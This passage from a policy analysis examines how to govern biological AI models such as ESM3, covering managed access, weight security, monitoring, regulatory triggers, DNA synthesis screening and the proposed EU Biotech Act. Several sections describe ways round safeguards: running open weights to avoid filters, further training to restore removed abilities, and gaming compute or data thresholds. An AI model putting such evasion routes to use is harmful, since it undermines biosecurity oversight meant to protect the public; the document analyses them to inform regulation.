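For "identifiable, legitimate users", checking an email address and institutional affiliation may be enough. Users who must give a reason for access might also have to show identification and evidence of scientific work, such as publications. To approve access for a specific project, the developer would look at funding documents or contact someone else at the institution. Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than those DNA companies make when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen.

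The scheme doesn't sort models by size. Its example of a level 2 tool is a broad model that was trained on diverse protein or DNA sequences and whose designs nobody has tested in a laboratory. The large ESM3 (case A) is at least as broad, and researchers have made and tested its designs, so it might belong at level 3. A narrow predictor of immune escape (case C) could reach level 3 or 4 if its data came from a dangerous virus.

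Several developers already manage access, though often partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but reserves the downloadable weights for non-commercial users. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in synthesis screening. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning tiered access for an AI platform that will combine many biological tools. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, explain that users will face stricter verification for riskier functions.

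Biohub's free online platform blocks keywords and sequences associated with controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers whose work is affected can ask for elevated access. But anyone who can run the open ESMC weights on their own computer avoids these filters. The filters may still stop unskilled users, but they would do little to hinder a skilled user with a good computer. An honest virologist who lacks such a computer would have to apply for permission.

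There is little evidence on how well access controls prevent misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found in June 2026 that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, even for leading general-purpose models. It recommends that companies report how easily users can get around safeguards and how often safeguards block harmless requests. GovAI's October report adds that trusted-access programmes, which serve vetted users, are evaluated less consistently than ordinary releases. This is worrying because these users may get a version with fewer restrictions.

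Cost is the main practical obstacle. An academic group would have to pay for servers, build an API, maintain it for years and check users, usually without extra funding. Rivera adds that such groups aren't well equipped to decide whom to trust, and concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological models. Carter and Butchello think managed access is right for the riskier models, and want funders to pay for hosting.

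The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because Carter and Butchello would leave very-low-risk tools completely open, while Rivera expects some future models to need restrictions and suggests that US national laboratories host them. Both proposals depend on a reliable way to rate a model's risk, which doesn't exist yet. Yassif writes that NTI's next steps are to define the risk tiers clearly and build a platform that demonstrates managed access. If lawmakers imposed the duty before such platforms existed, many university groups would probably have to choose between breaking the law and withholding their models.

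### Keeping the weights secure

Restricting access achieves little if someone can steal the weights, since a stolen copy works as well as a published one and the developer can't retrieve it. A security duty would therefore require developers to protect the weights from hackers and dishonest staff, and to set rules for approved users who receive a copy. For tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend licences that forbid any further sharing, which users would perhaps sign rather than accept with a click. A developer could also let users work with the weights on a protected computer that doesn't allow downloads.

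Large companies and national laboratories already have much of the necessary infrastructure. A university group with frequent staff changes would find it harder to comply, which is another argument for shared platforms. There seems to be no published evidence on how often people try to steal biological models.

Security also protects some models better than others. If the code and training data are public, a competent group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model without stealing anything. Researchers have rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as the open-source OpenFold. Repeating the large ESM3's training would be expensive enough to deter most people. A small model in case C might cost very little to rebuild, so securing its weights would matter much less than securing any unpublished training data.

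### Monitoring use and reporting incidents

Anyone who hosts a model can watch for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden jump in requests or a request that doesn't fit the user's stated work. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a fuller system modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. The host would check each user's identity and institution, screen the sequences that the model generates, and look for patterns over time that don't match the declared research.

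Identity checks and monitoring depend on each other. A developer that only checks identities can't tell when a legitimate user has gradually moved on to something dangerous, and one that monitors anonymous users may find a problem without knowing who is responsible.

The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 suggest that a company can detect at least some misuse of a general-purpose model, though they don't show how much Anthropic missed. No comparable record seems to exist for biological models. Carter and Butchello call many of the monitoring methods underdeveloped, and CEPI is still exploring an AI agent that would oversee its platform and flag possible risks.

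Reporting is harder to define than monitoring. Even where Article 55 requires incident reports, GovAI found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings. With a protein model, the worrying event may be a design that nobody ever makes, which a duty triggered only by actual harm would miss. A useful duty would also have to cover near misses, such as stolen weights, repeated attempts to evade a filter, or the discovery that someone has restored an ability the developer removed.

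Monitoring users reduces their privacy. A drug company's requests may reveal what it is working on, and one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation. False alarms would mostly affect people who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons. An open release avoids these problems, but the developer then learns almost nothing about how people use the model.

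### The open-science objection

Many academic developers object to restrictions not only because of the cost but also on principle, because science depends on other people being able to check a result and build on it. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. Outsiders could make only ten predictions a day, with a fixed set of small molecules, so they couldn't test the claims properly. The researchers also warned that others would waste time and money rebuilding the model. An API also usually prevents users from adapting a model to their own problem, which is often why they want the model.

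Restrictions could also favour rich and well-known institutions. A developer will recognise a famous university more readily than a new laboratory in a poor country, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this concern repeatedly. If the US government ran the platform, some foreign scientists might be unable to use it. Data controls have a similar effect, because only wealthy groups can generate their own data.

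The third part of the objection is that biosecurity duties could hinder defence against disease. Biohub describes how BioNTech and InstaDeep trained an earlier ESM model further on coronavirus spike proteins and used it to flag all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. That work needed an adaptable model and viral data, both of which biosecurity duties would restrict. If a duty delays that kind of research during an outbreak, more people could die.

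These arguments are weak against evaluation, since a developer can test a model and still publish everything. They are much stronger against restrictions on access, although supporters of restrictions have some good replies. For example, a platform can give reviewers and qualified researchers the full model so they can reproduce results, and the code alone may be enough to judge a new method. Sharing in this way would have answered much of the complaint about AlphaFold 3. It still wouldn't let outsiders build on a model freely, which is how much of the field has progressed.

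On fairness, Carter and Butchello reply that open models aren't always accessible, since few laboratories could run a 98-billion-parameter model even if they had the weights, while an API needs only an internet connection. They are right about the largest models, provided that API access is free or cheap and the criteria for granting it are clear. A host can have wide discretion over who gets access. In 2024, ESM3's developers planned to prioritize early API access for work that could expand scientific knowledge and benefit the world. Biohub's predecessor didn't open the service more widely until January 2025, when it offered a free preview for a limited time. CEPI wants to define objective criteria in advance, while participants at a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 asked for decisions that take account of local circumstances. These aims will sometimes conflict, because a fixed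 rule is easier to check but more likely to exclude an unusual applicant with a good reason for access.

Defensive research is the hardest case because the same ability produces both the benefit and the danger. Elevated access and trusted research environments would help scientists who plan their work months ahead. For emergencies, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems right, but before an outbreak starts, officials would have to decide who can declare the exemption and how quickly.

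## What should trigger a duty

Each of these duties needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. Covering every biological AI model would be simple but wasteful, since only a small share of them seem to have worrying abilities. Voluntary safeguards are not enough either, according to Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, who wants clear triggers for action before a crisis. A law could select models by training compute, by training data, by what they can do or by what people use them for:

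| Trigger | The duty applies if | Who can check, and when | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training takes more than a set number of operations | The developer, before training; a regulator, from hardware and cloud records | Stop just below the number, or train someone else's open model further |
| Training data | The training set includes a listed type of sensitive data | Whoever holds the data, when the developer asks for it | Use public or AI-generated data instead |
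| Measured capability | The model reaches a set score or expert rating for a listed ability | Evaluators, after training and ideally before release | Test half-heartedly, or leave the last stage of training to someone else |
| Intended or actual use | The stated purpose, the expected results of the project or the behaviour of users is on a list | A funder, before work starts; a host, once people use the model | State a harmless purpose, or release the weights so that nobody can watch |

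### The American compute threshold

The only compute threshold written explicitly for biological models came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the US Department of Commerce if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "primarily on biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The EU later used 10²³ to help identify general-purpose models.

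As Halstead explains, the order required developers to describe their development plans and how they managed risk, including any efforts to find dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft. It did not require them to look for such capabilities or hold back a model that had them. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

The biological threshold affected very few models. In August 2024 Halstead counted xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica as the three publicly known models above it. But xTrimoPGLM came from China, and Galactica was a language model that Meta had trained largely on scientific text. That may be why Halstead also wrote that the rule might apply to only one existing model. Larger genomic models came later. Evo 2, trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been well above the threshold.

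The wording also left some doubt about which models it covered. Rivera puts AlphaFold 3 above the lower threshold, at 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP. But AlphaFold 3 was trained on protein structures as well as sequences, so Google DeepMind could have argued that this threshold didn't apply.

The word "primarily" created a bigger loophole. If it meant more than half, a model trained on 40% DNA and 60% ordinary text would have faced the 10²⁶ threshold instead, so its developer could have used a thousand times as much compute without having to report.

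### Why compute is a poorer guide in biology

Compute is a fairly good rough guide to how risky a chatbot is, because chatbots have similar designs and learn from similar text. With more compute, they tend to get better at most tasks, including dangerous ones. Biological models vary much more in design, data and purpose, so Halstead expects a weaker link between compute and risk.

Rivera compares AlphaFold 3 with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about 1/645 as much as AlphaFold 3 and far below the threshold. Rivera thinks designing new proteins may have more potential to create hazards than predicting their structures. The threshold would therefore have covered AlphaFold 3 but missed RFdiffusion, which is probably the more worrying model.

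Some useful models need very little compute. GEMME, which predicts the effects of mutations, has only a few parameters, but Rivera reports that it ranked tenth of 72 models on a standard set of tests, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. It would have to fall by a factor of nearly 500 to cover RFdiffusion. The rule would then also cover the open ESM3, from which the developer had removed viral data, and it would still miss GEMME.

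Further training is even harder to catch. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D, training a 40-billion-parameter model on ten million letters of DNA takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Evo 2. If those letters came from sensitive viruses, the model might gain an ability that its original developer had tried to keep out, with almost no change in total compute.

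In November 2023, a month after the executive order, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* argued that rules designed for language models might work less well for biological tools, which need less compute and are often open source.

Compute still has practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training a model, and a regulator can check it without handling anything dangerous. It could reasonably trigger a light duty, such as registering a large model, because registering a harmless model would put little burden on the developer. Restricting access based on compute alone would be much harder to justify, and a small model is not necessarily safe.

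### Sensitive training data

Training data should be a better guide to hazard than compute, because biological models learn mostly by finding patterns in data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects them to keep learning this way, because nobody understands the rules of much of the biology well enough to program them in.

The five Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues could supply a legal definition of sensitive data, based on what a model could learn from it:

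- Level 4 covers changes that make viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.
- Level 3 covers the same kinds of traits, and resistance to medical treatments, in virus families likely to infect people.
- Level 2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect, in families that could cause pandemics in animals.
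- Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other eukaryotes.
- Level 0 covers everything else.

Bloomfield and colleagues attach controls to the data, but a law could use the same data levels to decide which developers have duties. For example, using level 1 data might trigger a duty to assess the finished model, while using level 3 data might also require the developer to get permission before releasing the weights.

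The best time to check is when the developer obtains the data, because it may be hard to tell from the finished model what data it was trained on. A data holder could keep tamper-resistant logs of who had access, or hide identifiers in a dataset to trace leaks. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that these identifiers are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

A developer could avoid the trigger by using data that is already public, since the proposed controls apply only to new data. A developer could also avoid it by using one model to generate data about a sensitive virus and training another model on the results. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly train on AI-generated data because good measurements are scarce, and it recommends that any central office for biological data cover such data too.

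The levels also have a large gap. Levels 1 to 4 list only data about viruses, so data on toxins and bacteria falls into level 0 by default. A model that designs toxic molecules could therefore avoid the trigger. However, Bloomfield and colleagues call their lists preliminary, and lawmakers could extend them.

The trigger would also cover some models needlessly. A team designing a vaccine may need level 3 data even if its model is useless for making a virus more dangerous. Broad models are hard to classify. The large ESM3 model appears to have learned from viral proteins, which suggests level 1. But it also learned from function labels, and level 3 includes sequences of human viruses with notes on their function, so a literal reading might put ESM3 in level 3. Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers and scientists to settle such questions in technical documents, which would have to happen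 before anyone could enforce the rule.

Other American proposals could make a data trigger easier to apply. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want common criteria for rating datasets and a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose which categories of biological data they used. They would also extend the tiered access that the US National Institutes of Health applies to its database of genetic and health records. Researchers need approval to use the database's more sensitive data, and can use the riskiest data only in a cloud environment.

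Rivera prefers a "passport" that would let researchers complete training and checks once instead of for every project. This would reduce the burden on honest users. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced a bill to designate biological data a strategic national resource, but that designation alone would not impose any duties on model developers.

### Measured capability

Capability is the most direct trigger, because what a model can do matters more than how its developer made it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want duties to increase with capability and to cover biological models that fall below the compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

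The first task is to list the abilities that should trigger a duty. Pannu and colleagues match AI abilities to the types of experiment that US policy already treats as dual-use research of concern, meaning research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. One such ability is designing changes that make a pathogen more transmissible. In May 2025 they judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, which involved generating viral variants that evade immunity. Rivera takes two more examples from the National Academies: inferring how dangerous or transmissible a pathogen is from its sequence, and generating new viruses that can replicate.

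A measured capability can't trigger the duty to test a model, because no one can measure capability without testing the model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the regulator also cover models because they were trained on biological data, which would bring in more than a thousand tools. Rivera would instead cover federally funded projects expected to produce a model with a worrying ability, which is narrower but relies on a forecast.

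Developers also can't yet reliably benchmark the wide range of biological tools, according to *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026). The paper calls for tests that run on a computer but use data validated in the laboratory, which would be cheaper than making and testing every design.

Companies have struggled to write precise thresholds even for chatbots, which have far more tests than biological models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares their policies. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but unlike earlier versions, it doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed them. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. Companies can reasonably use their own judgement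 like this, but a legal duty would need a clearer test, or developers and regulators could argue indefinitely about whether it applied.

### Rating models without testing them

In August 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which worked on the Global Risk Index, published a method that avoids some of these problems, *Capability-Based Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, explains the general approach. Assessors judge each model's capabilities by reading the published literature and talking to experts, rather than by testing the model directly.

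This is cheaper than laboratory work and avoids creating dangerous designs to test whether a model can. CLTR wants the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to lead regular assessments of a broad range of tools. Halstead recommends something similar and suggests that a worrying result could lead to closer study, research on safeguards, voluntary guidance or new legal requirements. In time, developers of especially risky tools might need government approval before publishing them.

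The Global Risk Index is a rating of this kind. Its scores combine a tool's abilities with its maturity and availability, which makes sense for judging present risk. But a legal trigger based on those scores could miss a capable model that scores lower because its developer keeps it private, which is when an assessment would be most useful. A law should probably rate capability separately and use availability to decide what the developer must do.

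Assessors using this method must also wait until someone has written about a model, and by then its weights may be public. A regulator could still use the method to impose duties on hosted models or on the next version of an open one. Secrecy is another difficulty. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed. Halstead would also keep such results private, to avoid drawing attention to dangerous tools. A regulator could do the same, but it would have to tell the developers concerned and give them a way to appeal.

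### If-then rules

An if-then rule sets in advance which safeguard applies if a model reaches a certain threshold. Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to biological models in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report from December. They identify hazardous capabilities, set a risk threshold for each and match each threshold to policy responses, including preparations that governments can make before a model reaches it. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current rules can't respond to new hazards in near real time.

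Participants at a 2025 expert workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured thresholds with responses agreed in advance. They also wanted measurable indicators of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

If-then rules could help people who disagree about today's risk agree on a law. People who think current models are harmless can accept a restriction that applies only if a more dangerous one appears, while those who are more worried get a commitment to act without having to win the argument again later. RAND's lead author on an earlier report told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", so there may still be time to decide on the responses.

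A response that begins only after someone has published a dangerous model comes too late to stop people downloading it. The National Academies therefore proposed monitoring data as well as models. If researchers collect a certain dataset, agencies should watch for the capability it might make possible, and if that capability appears, they should look for the next change in risk. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) develops this into a set of observable indicators, including new datasets, better model performance and falling barriers to making and testing designs.

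For the narrow immune-escape predictor in case C, a simple version might have three stages:

1. If a group obtains level 3 data to train a model, then it must notify the regulator.
2. If the model predicts immune escape better than the tools available at a fixed date, then an independent evaluator must examine it before release.
3. If the evaluator finds that the improvement would substantially help with misuse, then the group must offer the model only through managed access.

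OpenAI's "High" threshold also uses a fixed date, comparing the help a model provides with that of tools available in 2021. The first two stages mostly take up the group's time, and only the third limits what other scientists can do with the model, so the evidence required rises with the burden.

The thresholds are hard to set. One that is too low would restrict models that add almost nothing to existing tools, while one that is too high might exempt the first dangerous model. Nobody has enough data on uplift from biological models to set the third threshold with much confidence, so a regulator could begin with the first two stages and use the results to set it.

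### Intended and actual use

A developer's stated purpose is a poor trigger for duties meant to prevent misuse, as the EU's high-risk rules show, but a research project's purpose is more useful. Pannu and colleagues note that biosecurity experts have long emphasised what an experiment is meant to do, such as make a pathogen more transmissible. Scientists usually have to explain their aims to get funding, and most have no reason to hide them, so a funder can ask questions before anyone trains a model.

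A May 2024 US policy on risky biological research included voluntary guidance for reviewing computational work. Rivera would make review mandatory for a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research. Institutions would weigh risks and benefits before the government awarded a grant. Researchers would need a risk-reduction plan that included cybersecurity, as well as an evaluation before release. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, an August 2026 editorial, describes a related proposal by Hanke and colleagues for a risk-benefit review before development begins.

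This kind of review would suit case C well, because the whole project concerns a sensitive trait. It would probably miss the large ESM3, whose developer wanted a broad protein model and wasn't studying a particular pathogen. It would also miss companies that don't take public money, unless the law covered private research too. Some low-risk virology projects would face extra paperwork only because of their subject.

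How a model is actually used is better evidence of intent, but this can be observed only after release, and only if someone hosts the model. Actual use is therefore a sensible trigger for a duty to report but a poor one for a duty to test.

### The five cases compared

The table uses the old American threshold for compute and level 1 for data. The capability column assumes a regulator has agreed on a list of abilities and a usable test for each.

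| | Compute | Data | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: large ESM3, through an API** | Covered, at about 11 times the threshold | Probably covered | Uncertain until someone tests it | Missed at the start; the host might notice misuse |
| **B: open ESM3** | Missed, at about 1/37 of the threshold | Probably missed, because the developer filtered out viral data | Probably missed at release, but further training could change the answer | Missed, and nobody can watch its users |
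| **C: narrow immune-escape predictor** | Missed | Covered, probably at level 3 or 4 | Covered if it works well | Covered by a review of research aims, missed by a test of product purpose |
| **D: agent running biological models** | The parts may be covered, but not the combination | Only the biological model may be covered | Covered if evaluators test the parts together | The agent's host might notice misuse |
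| **E: general-purpose model trained further on biology** | Usually missed, because most of its data is still text | Covered if the new data is sensitive | Covered if someone tests the altered version | Covered only if the project has a listed aim |

A trigger based on compute performs worst on the narrow model in case C and the altered model in case E. It would also needlessly cover a model as large as Evo 2 trained only on crop genomes. A trigger based on data performs much better on both cases, and it places the duty on whoever adds the sensitive data, even if someone else trained the original model. The projects it would needlessly cover are mostly vaccine and surveillance projects, which could tolerate a short assessment but perhaps not a ban on sharing.

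A capability trigger would in principle misclassify the fewest models, but regulators would need one of the other triggers to decide whose models to test. The most promising arrangement is probably to have data and research aims trigger an assessment, and to base any restrictions on the assessment's result. A compute threshold could be a backstop for very large models whose developers use only unlisted data. It would cover the large ESM3 even if lawyers disagreed about the model's data level.

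Case D would still need a special rule. The August editorial describes an argument by Holko that biological risk increasingly lies in how components combine, so a system can comply at every step and still produce an unsafe result. A law that required assessments only of individual models would miss this risk. The rule could require the agent's developer to assess the agent together with the biological models it is set up to run, and to repeat the assessment whenever the developer adds a model with a listed capability. It would not cover models that users connect themselves.

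## Synthesis screening and the proposed EU Biotech Act

Choosing which models to regulate would matter less if someone else could reliably stop a dangerous design before it became an organism or toxin. Most laboratories buy their longer pieces of DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order before making it. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (December 2025) would make these checks compulsory across the EU. It would also have a group of experts monitor biological AI models that the AI Act doesn't cover, but it would place no duties on their developers.

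### How screening works

Companies differ in the details, but a careful supplier works roughly like this:

1. It checks who the customer is, where they work and whether that institution exists.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, such as genes from dangerous viruses. It usually also works out which protein the DNA would produce, because many different DNA sequences produce the same one.
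3. If the software finds a close match, a specialist looks at it. Many matches are innocent, since dangerous organisms share a lot of their genes with harmless relatives.
4. If the specialist is still worried, the supplier asks the customer what the DNA is for and whether they have suitable facilities.
5. The supplier fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and may tell the authorities.

Checks on customers and checks on sequences make up for each other's weaknesses. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but screening software alone can't establish that. Nor can a supplier work out what the DNA does from a customer's respectable address.

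Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, so the main burden of screening is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and that its software flags 97% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones. The specialist would then have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find about 10 dangerous ones. If the software flagged 5% of harmless orders instead, the specialist would have to review about 5,000. A supplier can't flag every slightly unusual order and stay in business.

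### Why regulators prefer to act on materials

The main attraction of screening is that the same check applies to a sequence whether it came from ESM3, a chatbot, a published paper or the customer's own ideas. Screening also still works after a developer has published a model's weights, when most controls on the model have stopped working.

Screening also fits the protein designers' argument that a model's output is not a hazard until someone physically makes it. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a model, so inspectors have fewer parties to check. Screening also barely affects scientists who never order anything on the list, whereas restricting a broad model affects everyone who uses it.

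The Commission also makes an economic argument that national screening rules differ or don't exist, which raises costs for companies that work in several countries and puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. A supplier that turns away suspicious customers loses money if a competitor serves them, and a common rule removes much of that problem.

These points explain why a regulator with limited time might start with a few suppliers of physical goods rather than with more than a thousand biological AI tools whose risks nobody can yet measure well. They do not show that screening is enough by itself.

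### What the proposal would require of suppliers

The rules are in Chapter VIII, Section 2 of the proposal. The table lists who would have to do what.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Anyone who supplies a listed product | Supply it only to people with a legitimate need |
| 44 | Suppliers, commercial or not | Check the customer's identity, affiliation and intended use, and keep records for three years |
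| 45 | In effect, makers and sellers of benchtop DNA machines | Build in a way to screen for sequences of concern |
| 46 | Commercial suppliers and online marketplaces | Refuse suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours |
| 48 and 50 | Member states | Inspect and audit suppliers |
| 51 | Member states | Set penalties, which may include fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover |
| 52 | A new advisory group | Monitor biosecurity risks, including those from AI models |
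| 53 | The Commission and member states | Respond to the group's advice and alerts |

The listed products are the "biotechnology products of concern" in Annex I. In explaining the proposal, the Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Article 43 covers supply to customers in the EU and supply from the EU to customers elsewhere.

A supplier would judge whether a customer has a legitimate need by looking at things such as their publications, facilities and any orders that other suppliers have refused. It would have to assess each transaction, but it wouldn't have to repeat the full check if it had verified the same customer in the past five years and the new order was similar in kind and scale. The rules would apply by analogy to suppliers that aren't businesses, so a university laboratory that sends listed DNA to another university would have to make the checks,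 but it wouldn't have to check its own employees.

Article 45 covers benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier checks the order. The machine must contain the screening mechanism, and its maker must not store the database there in a form that users could extract. That restriction is sensible, because a readable list of every sequence the machine blocks would be useful to someone planning to misuse DNA synthesis. The article covers machines that companies "make available" in the EU, so it probably wouldn't apply to those already in laboratories.

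Article 46 gives examples of suspicious behaviour, such as asking for delivery to a home address without a research reason, or stating an intended use that doesn't match the customer's job. Suppliers would have to report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Reports would go to a national contact point with links to the police. National inspectors could visit suppliers, ask for records and place test orders.

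Member states must have effective penalties, but the 5% fines are optional, and states may impose them only on businesses that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Penalties could therefore vary considerably between countries, which is odd in a law that the Commission justifies partly by the need for a level playing field.

A larger weakness is that the articles cover customer checks in much more detail than sequence screening. Synthesis machines must screen sequences, but no article directly requires DNA companies to do so. The duty is implied, since a company can't know whether an order is a listed product without comparing it with the list. But no article sets a standard for that comparison, and the audits in Article 50 mainly cover customer checks and the handling of suspicious transactions, so a company with old screening software could probably claim to comply.

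The Commission could later fix many of the gaps in the proposed Act's screening rules by issuing guidance on what counts as a sequence of concern, or by using its power under Article 43 to set thresholds and technical parameters in Annex I. Parliament and the Council could also add a performance standard now, which would be safer than relying on the Commission to act later.

### What Article 52 would do about AI models

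A month before the Commission published its proposal, Hopkins argued that the AI Act left highly capable biological models completely unregulated. The Commission more or less concedes this in Article 52 of the proposal, which provides for AI models in biological applications that are "not covered by" the AI Act but may still pose "biological systemic risk".

The article would set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity with up to 25 independent experts, whom the Commission would appoint. They would monitor what the models can do and how risky they are throughout their life cycle, and help to write guidance for developers. What happens if they find a worrying model depends on whether the AI Act covers it:

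- If the AI Act doesn't cover the model, the group must send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states. The alert must give reasons and say how to contact the developer. A formal decision of the group can trigger it, and so can half of the members acting on their own initiative.
- If the AI Act does cover the model, the group must tell the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models. The panel may then alert the AI Office, but it doesn't have to.

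This improves on the present position, in which nobody in the EU is responsible for monitoring specialist biological models. The experts need only "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk to issue an alert, so they wouldn't have to wait for uplift trials that nobody has run.

Article 52 refers to AI models "as described in" the AI Act, but the AI Act defines only general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the group would monitor only those models, and the alert for models outside the AI Act would never apply. A court would probably avoid that result, but legislators should still correct the phrase, which is easy to do.

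The meaning of "covered" is harder to settle. The hosted version of ESM3 (case A) may well be an AI system under the AI Act, even though almost none of the Act's duties apply to it. If that makes the model "covered", the advisory group would have to send its alert to the scientific panel. The alert is meant to fill the gap in the rules for models that aren't general-purpose, but the panel can do little about such models. It would be better to ask whether Article 55 of the AI Act applies to a model, and to send the alert straight to the Commission if it doesn't.

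Under Article 53, the Commission and national governments would have to respond to an alert with "appropriate measures" to contain the danger. (This provision cites the wrong part of Article 52, a point about encouraging dialogue, but the meaning is clear enough.) The Commission would also have to monitor biological systemic risk from these models and propose ways to reduce it. The options listed include regulation on assessing and mitigating that risk.

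All these duties fall on public bodies. No article in the chapter requires a developer to test a model, report the results, answer the experts' questions or restrict access. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, likewise describes screening and reporting obligations for certain products and equipment, and monitoring for AI models.

The chapter's enforcement powers do not cover model developers either. National inspectors could demand records and visit premises, but only to check compliance with the obligations in Section 2, and none of those apply to developers. By contrast, the AI Act already lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models.

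Suppose the experts find a freely downloadable model that is unusually good at predicting how a virus could evade immunity (case C). They send the alert, and an official asks the developer to take down the weights. The developer can refuse. The official might look for a power in national law, but the instruction to take "appropriate measures" probably isn't precise enough to justify an order against a private company or a university. Even if the developer agrees, people may already have copies. The group would often learn about a model by reading about it, because developers have no duty to tell the group anything before release.

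As drafted, Article 53 mostly commits the Commission to considering regulation later. Lawmakers could make an alert more useful with little extra drafting. After an alert, they could require the developer to answer the group's questions, let an independent evaluator examine the model, and hold back any further release until the evaluation was finished. To catch open models in time, they would also need an earlier trigger, such as a duty to notify the group before releasing a model trained on sensitive viral data. These duties would affect very few developers.

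Other parts of the proposal encourage people to build more of these models. Article 33 would support projects that improve data for training AI in health biotechnology, including "large-scale and general-purpose models". Those who hold the improved data would have to share it on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Under Article 41, supported projects for detecting new biological threats would help put their sequencing data promptly into a European archive.

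These are good aims, and quick sharing could save lives in an outbreak. But they are in tension with the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to keep a small amount of the most sensitive virus data in controlled environments. Article 33 mentions "responsible use", but its specific conditions cover quality, standards and compatibility, not whether training on the data could give a model dangerous capabilities. The Commission would already be deciding which projects to recognise, so it could fairly easily ask them to rate the biosecurity risk of their data first.

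### Whether software could go on the list

Another way to cover developers might be to add biological models to Annex I. The Commission could amend the annex by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't need the full legislative procedure. Article 43(2) lets the Commission add product categories to reflect new scientific evidence, biosecurity risks or patterns of misuse, and doesn't expressly include or exclude software or model weights.

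Supporters of adding biological AI models to the list could argue that the Commission's power to add items is broad and exists to keep up with new risks. They could also argue that a supplier "makes available" a set of weights to a customer when those weights help people design dangerous organisms. Article 43(2) also allows thresholds and exclusions, so the Commission could list only models with particular abilities.

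The case against is stronger. The checks in Articles 44 and 46 are plainly about goods. Suppliers must record the quantities that customers order and look out for odd labelling, shipping and delivery addresses. The proposal also has a separate term for AI models in biological applications and covers them in separate articles, which leave it to the Commission to propose regulation of them. It would be strange if the Commission could bypass those articles by adding a line to an annex. The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and regulating a whole new class of people is arguably an essential change. A developer who challenged such an act in court would have a good chance of winning.

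Adding model weights to the list would also be a poor way to regulate models, even if it were legal. The developer would have to check the identity and intended use of everyone who downloaded the weights, so anonymous open release would end. A university group would have to run the same checks before sending the weights to colleagues elsewhere. Yet nobody would have to evaluate the model before or after it was listed, although most people find evaluation easier to accept than restricting access, which is the most disputed duty.

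The same power is much more useful for DNA itself. The Commission could change suppliers' screening parameters as AI tools produce sequences that look less and less like natural ones, without waiting years for a new law.

### Where the proposal stands

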